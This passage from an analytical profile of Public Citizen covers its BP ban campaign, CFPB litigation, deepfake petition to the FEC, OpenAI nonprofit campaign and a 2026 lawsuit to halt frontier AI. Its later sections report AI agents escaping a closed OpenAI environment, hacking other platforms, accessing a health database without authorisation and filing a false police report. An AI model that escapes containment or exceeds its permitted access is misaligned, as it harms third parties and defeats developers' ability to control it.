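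The settlement ended the ban after 16 months. In return, BP accepted five years of ethics and safety requirements, checked by an independent auditor, according to PBS's *Ban lifted, BP can resume work*. Slocum protested in Public Citizen's *Taxpayers Lose With EPA Decision to Allow BP to Obtain Federal Contracts* (2014) that the deal let "a corporate felon and repeat offender off the hook". In April, Public Citizen and other groups delivered about 60,000 signatures asking the EPA to exclude BP for its entire probation, according to Common Dreams' *Four Years After BP's Deepwater Horizon Dumped 200 Million Gallons* (2014).

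### Who got BP banned

The evidence suggests that the ban resulted from the EPA's own deliberations, although Public Citizen's biography of Weissman attributes it to "a rigorous campaign" that he and the organisation headed. According to ProPublica's *Latest Sanction Against BP Goes Beyond Gulf Spill*, the EPA had considered a wider ban on BP since at least 2005 and was close to a decision in January 2010, three months before the explosion. ProPublica's *EPA Officials Weighing Sanctions Against BP's U.S. Operations* (2010) reported that the agency had also broken off settlement talks with BP by 21 May 2010 to take the new disaster into account. That report appeared more than two weeks before Public Citizen wrote to the Defense Department.

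The EPA gave its own reasons for suspending BP in *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government* (2012). It cited BP's "lack of business integrity", as reflected in the criminal charges, and said suspension was standard practice when a criminal case raises doubts about a contractor. The chronology in the EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) lists only charges, convictions and legal filings, and does not mention Public Citizen.

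Officials rarely record a petition as a reason for a legal decision, so the campaign may still have had some influence, but BP's convictions and guilty plea are enough to explain the suspension. The biography also describes a ban "during a probation period", but the ban ended little more than a year into BP's five-year probation, which began in January 2013. Public Citizen can fairly claim that it demanded the penalty early and defended it in court.

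### Financial reform and the lawsuit over the Bureau

In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to protect people who borrow money or use banks. Public Citizen's biography of Weissman credits him with pushing for strong legislation, and the organisation claims to have helped create the Bureau. Many groups lobbied for the law, and it is hard to tell how much difference any one of them made.

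In early 2025 Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director under President Trump, halted much of its work and began large-scale layoffs. Public Citizen's lawyers went to court to stop him, representing the Bureau's staff union, the civil rights organisation NAACP, the National Consumer Law Center and others. The plaintiffs argued that Vought was in effect dismantling an agency that Congress had required to exist, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument* (2026).

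In March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction that blocked mass layoffs while the case continued. The government appealed, and on 15 August two of the three appeal judges cancelled the injunction. They held that the plaintiffs had wrongly treated a series of separate decisions as a single plan to shut the Bureau down, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. The third judge, Cornelia Pillard, replied that the injunction only kept the Bureau from being destroyed before the courts could decide whether the plans were legal.

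The full appeals court agreed in December to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB*. Gupta, Friedman and colleagues (2026) presented the plaintiffs' arguments in *En Banc Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* ahead of a hearing in February. They work for Gupta Wessler, a private law firm, so Public Citizen shares the credit for this case too.

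The government had first tried to cut up to 90 per cent of the Bureau's staff. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reported that, after repeated defeats in court, it proposed in March 2026 to cut about two-thirds, and that on 19 June the full appeals court refused to let it do so immediately. The judges sent the new plan back to the district court but kept control of the appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026). By then the lawsuit had delayed the layoffs for more than a year, but these rulings concerned temporary protection and did not decide whether dismantling the Bureau was illegal.

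### Lisa Gilbert and the co-presidency

Public Citizen made Lisa Gilbert co-president in July 2024. She had worked on campaign finance and government ethics at the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, another organisation with roots in Nader's work, and had run outreach campaigns for groups including the Sierra Club and the Human Rights Campaign. She joined Public Citizen in 2010 and rose from deputy director to director of Congress Watch, then became vice president of legislative affairs and, in 2020, executive vice president.

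Gilbert's speciality is building coalitions. Public Citizen listed three of them when it announced her promotion:

- **Declaration for American Democracy**, which she founded, has more than 250 member groups and campaigns for voting rights and campaign finance laws.
- **Not Above the Law**, which she founded and co-leads, has more than 100 members and seeks to hold Trump accountable for what it considers abuses of the rule of law.
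- **The Clean Budget Coalition**, which she runs, has more than 120 members and tries to keep unrelated policy changes out of government spending bills.

The first coalition helped get the For the People Act, a package of election reforms, through the House of Representatives, according to Public Citizen's *Lisa Gilbert*. The act never became law. Public Citizen has also kept Weissman's promise to organise people in person, and in 2025 it helped organise the nationwide "No Kings" protests against Trump.

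Weissman called Gilbert "a master coalition builder" and said he hoped they would make Public Citizen more effective together. Gilbert said more people now saw the need for "stronger public protections to rein in corporate power". She told The Hill's *Lobbying World* that Public Citizen was "unapologetically progressive" and would stay that way whoever won the 2024 presidential election. InfluenceWatch has since complained that much of Public Citizen's work consists of suing the Trump administration and opposing laws that Trump supports.

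Public Citizen did not announce a formal division of work between the co-presidents. Both sit on the boards of the two organisations and write the newsletter's editorial together. The newsletter contrasted Gilbert's collaborative style with Weissman's long knowledge of the organisation, and named two of her priorities: reducing corporate influence in politics and protecting privacy as technology advances.

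## How artificial intelligence became part of Public Citizen's work

One of Weissman's early reasons for taking up artificial intelligence (AI) was its use in elections. In February 2023 Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, complained that a fake news outlet on Twitter had cloned his voice to make him appear to condone police brutality. The recording was a deepfake, which is an AI-generated image, audio clip or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Federal law did not require campaigns to label such material, and Weissman feared that candidates in the 2024 presidential election would use it against each other.

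### The petition to the Federal Election Commission

On 16 May 2023 Public Citizen sent a petition for rulemaking to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law. Such a petition formally asks a US agency to write or change a regulation. Weissman signed the petition with Craig Holman, a Public Citizen lobbyist.

An existing law, 52 U.S.C. 30124, bars candidates and people working for them from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. In Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against "Fraudulent Misrepresentation"* (2023), Weissman and Holman argued that a candidate who released a deepfake of a rival would violate this law. They asked the Federal Election Commission to say so in a regulation or in guidance.

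The six commissioners split 3–3 along party lines on 22 June, so the petition failed before the public could comment on it. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, said the commission lacked jurisdiction and had already asked Congress to extend it. The Democrats answered that the commission normally took comments before deciding whether to write a rule, and that comments might have helped settle whether it had jurisdiction, according to Common Dreams' *'Shocking Failure'* (2023). Weissman called the vote "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency".

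That same month, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had published fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Republicans disliked. Public Citizen asked DeSantis to take them down and to promise not to deceive voters with deepfakes.

Public Citizen filed again on 13 July, replying to the objection about jurisdiction. It also announced that members of both houses of Congress would circulate letters of support. On 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to invite comments. The notice, Garr's *Comments sought on amending regulation to include deliberately deceptive Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the public until 16 October, and the commission received more than 2,000 responses.

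### The case for the commission's authority

Weissman and Holman made their fullest argument in a comment of 11 October, Public Citizen (2023). They took a narrow reading of the law, which the former Republican commissioner Lee Goodman had published in 2018, and argued that deepfakes met all four of its conditions:

- The audience must be wrong about who is speaking. In a deepfake, one campaign writes the words and its opponent appears to say them.
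- No disclosure clears up the mistake. If Jones posts a fake video of Smith, viewers may know that Jones posted it and still believe Smith said those things. Only a label saying that the video is fake would help.
- A reasonable person would believe the message. Weissman and Holman thought that fake images and audio had already reached this standard and that video soon would.
- The sender means to deceive. They would presume this, but allow a campaign to show that it had passed on a deepfake in good faith.

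They also had to address free speech, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects many lies. They argued that a candidate can correct a lie about her views and let voters judge, but if she denies a realistic fake recording, voters have to weigh her self-interested denial against what they have seen and heard. They accepted exceptions for parody and clearly labeled deepfakes.

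Weissman and Holman admitted that the law applied only to candidates and their agents. A rule would therefore not have covered the outside groups whose spending *Citizens United* had freed from limits. They said that only new legislation could cover those groups.

### Why the commission refused

On 19 September 2024 the commission voted, with support from both parties, not to write a rule. Its Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, gave his reasons in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*.

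Cooksey's main reason was that the law covers only lies about who is behind a message. He cited a case from a 2000 congressional race in California. A Republican campaign had attacked its Democratic opponent in a letter on the local Democrats' letterhead, and the campaign's name appeared only in tiny print on the back flap of the envelope. The commission pursued that case, but it dismissed a complaint about a satirical mailer that attributed invented words to a candidate, because a disclaimer named the real sender. Cooksey concluded that a candidate who openly publishes a deepfake of a rival commits something closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

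The Republican National Committee applied the same reasoning to the images of Trump and Fauci. It said they were lawful because the DeSantis campaign had not claimed to act for Trump, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*.

Cooksey's reading fits the commission's past decisions better than Public Citizen's does. But those decisions concerned letters, mailers and websites, where a reader who finds the sender's name usually knows whose words they are. A viewer of a convincing fake video doesn't know whose words they are hearing, even if the video names its sender. The mailer was also satire, which Weissman and Holman would have allowed too. The commission could probably have defended a rule, though a court might well have struck it down.

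Cooksey also argued that Congress would not be debating bills on AI in campaigns if the commission already had the power to act. This is weak evidence, because two of the bills he cited would bind everyone and a third would require labels. Even if Public Citizen was right about candidates, Congress would need to pass the bills for that.

He also objected on practical grounds, arguing that the commission had no technical expertise, that campaigns had so far made little use of AI, and that a clumsy rule would discourage legitimate speech and burden poorer campaigns most. He preferred to decide cases one by one. To show that fakery was not new, he recalled that in 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph of Senator Millard Tydings with a former Communist leader. People quickly recognised it as a fake, but Tydings still lost his seat. The story supports Weissman's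 point that a denial may not undo the damage.

Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the law was limited, but she thought the commission could have explained before the November election how it would treat disclaimers and what counted as deliberate deception.

The commission issued an interpretive rule, a form of guidance that does not bind campaigns, instead of a regulation. It confirmed that the ban applies "irrespective of the technology used" but did not answer Public Citizen's question about whether a deepfake of an opponent violates the ban.

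### State laws and federal pre-emption

After the first refusal in June 2023, Weissman said that Congress and the states now had to outlaw deceptive election deepfakes. California and Washington already banned such deepfakes for a period before an election unless they carried a clear label, and Public Citizen drafted a model law for other states. Five states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2023. State legislators could also go further than the commission by covering outside groups.

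Public Citizen then used the same approach on other subjects. In August 2025 it published a model state law on insurers' use of AI to decide what health care to cover, and in October it published another to protect children from manipulative chatbots. A month later it launched a tracker of state bills on AI in health coverage.

Federal pre-emption of state laws threatened all of this work. In 2025 technology companies supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but Congress rejected it, according to *OpenAI Sued for Wrongful Death, AI Super PAC Launched*, a newsletter from Tech Oversight, which campaigns against those companies. That December President Trump promised an executive order to stop states from regulating AI and to withhold federal money from states whose rules the White House considered too burdensome. Many state attorneys general opposed pre-emption, PYMNTS reported.

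In *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025), Public Citizen told a Senate subcommittee that it wanted binding national rules on AI as well as state rules. JB Branch, who leads its work on federal AI policy, made a similar case to a House committee on 10 December. Branch (2025) said the harms of AI were "no longer speculative" and included fraud, workplace surveillance, automated discrimination and sexual images of children.

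The organisation also studied who was lobbying Congress. *Generative Influence* (2026) found that lobbying on AI had grown by 265 per cent in three years. Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 of the lobbyists, or about 30 per cent. Clients in nearly every industry lobbied on AI, and they did not all want the same thing, so the growth does not measure opposition to regulation.

### The campaign over OpenAI's nonprofit

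OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit affiliate under the nonprofit's control. On 9 January and 5 March 2024, and again later, Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI still deserved nonprofit status.

Weissman argued that OpenAI had promised to put safety and the public interest before profit but now behaved more aggressively than its commercial competitors. He said in *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation* that the law should "no longer treat OpenAI as a nonprofit". A sale of employees' shares had valued the company at $86 billion. Public Citizen wanted any valuation of the nonprofit's assets to include its control over the business. A charity's assets have to stay in charitable use, so a higher valuation would increase what OpenAI owed the public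 if it stopped being a charity.

By 2025 OpenAI planned to give its nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company. On 12 September Public Citizen asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, to reject the plan. Weissman had already argued that the nonprofit no longer acted like a charity.

OpenAI did restructure. In November 2026, Public Citizen sued both OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the OpenAI Foundation. The campaign had not persuaded officials to break the link between the two.

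### Hacking by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. Public Citizen then asked Congress for immediate hearings and for federal emergency powers, so that the government would not have to rely on a company to shut down a dangerous model.

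On 27 August, dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that there was only a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks by AI. They asked governments to pay for better defences and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

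Branch, not Weissman, accused the companies of hypocrisy. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, he said they had released powerful systems and fought regulation, and were now asking for help with dangers they had helped create. The letter alone does not prove hypocrisy, because a company can sincerely fear cyberattacks and still object to a particular bill. Branch argued more convincingly that a threat serious enough for urgent government action was also serious enough for binding rules on the companies.

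In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, and Public Citizen called for investigations in *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*. Around the end of the month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In November Arizona opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and others over what it called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI (Claims Journal, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents*, 2026). The incidents alone gave officials enough reason to act, so neither investigation is good evidence of Public Citizen's influence.

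### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November. The other plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents them with other outside lawyers.

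The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, a statute against unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- using AI systems to improve themselves in repeated cycles
- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
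- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

A practice is unlawful under the statute if it breaks another law. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property themselves. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the four groups claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI.

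The plaintiffs' evidence includes incidents that they say AI agents carried out without human control. Besides the July escape, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

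The rest of the evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

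These statements make it hard for the companies to claim they did not know of the danger. They do not show that building the technology is illegal, and Amodei's estimate also implies a 75 per cent chance that things go well. The hacking incidents are better evidence of a nuisance because the harm has already happened. But a judge who accepted that evidence could order stricter containment of AI agents without halting all new models, so the plaintiffs still have to justify the broader order they want.

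They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying new frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. In a message to supporters, which Sommer (2026) reposted, Weissman and Gilbert described this as a pause until "enforceable safety standards are in place". The length of the pause would therefore depend on legislators or regulators, who had not yet set such standards.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and the court had not ruled.

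Florida asked for such an order before the nonprofits did. It sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October and want to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

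### Weissman's view of the danger

In June 2023, Common Dreams quoted Weissman as saying that AI posed "a significant threat to truth and democracy as we know it". He feared that a hoax could change the result of an election and that voters would stop believing even genuine recordings. When Public Citizen refiled the petition in July, he said that people who could no longer tell real from fake could not run a functioning democracy. Gilbert and Holman made similar points in their statements.

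In November 2026, Weissman told reporters that AI executives were rushing ahead despite constant warnings that their products could endanger the public and "even civilization itself". He wanted the court to "freeze further AI development". Three years earlier, he and Holman had been willing to let candidates use deepfakes if they labelled them.

In the complaint, the plaintiffs say that the companies are "not wrong" about catastrophic risks, including the death of everyone on Earth, and Public Citizen is committed to that claim in court. Weissman did not necessarily go that far. In their message to supporters, he and Gilbert set aside "some of the CEO's most grandiose claims" and pointed to what AI systems had already done.

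His public emphasis therefore changed greatly, from what people might do with AI to what AI systems might do by themselves. It is less clear how much his beliefs changed. His 2023 statements were about campaign ads, so they would have left out other dangers even if he already worried about them, and AI agents had not yet started hacking companies on their own. His 2024 criticism of OpenAI falls between the two positions, since he was already complaining that the company had put commercial interests ahead of safety.
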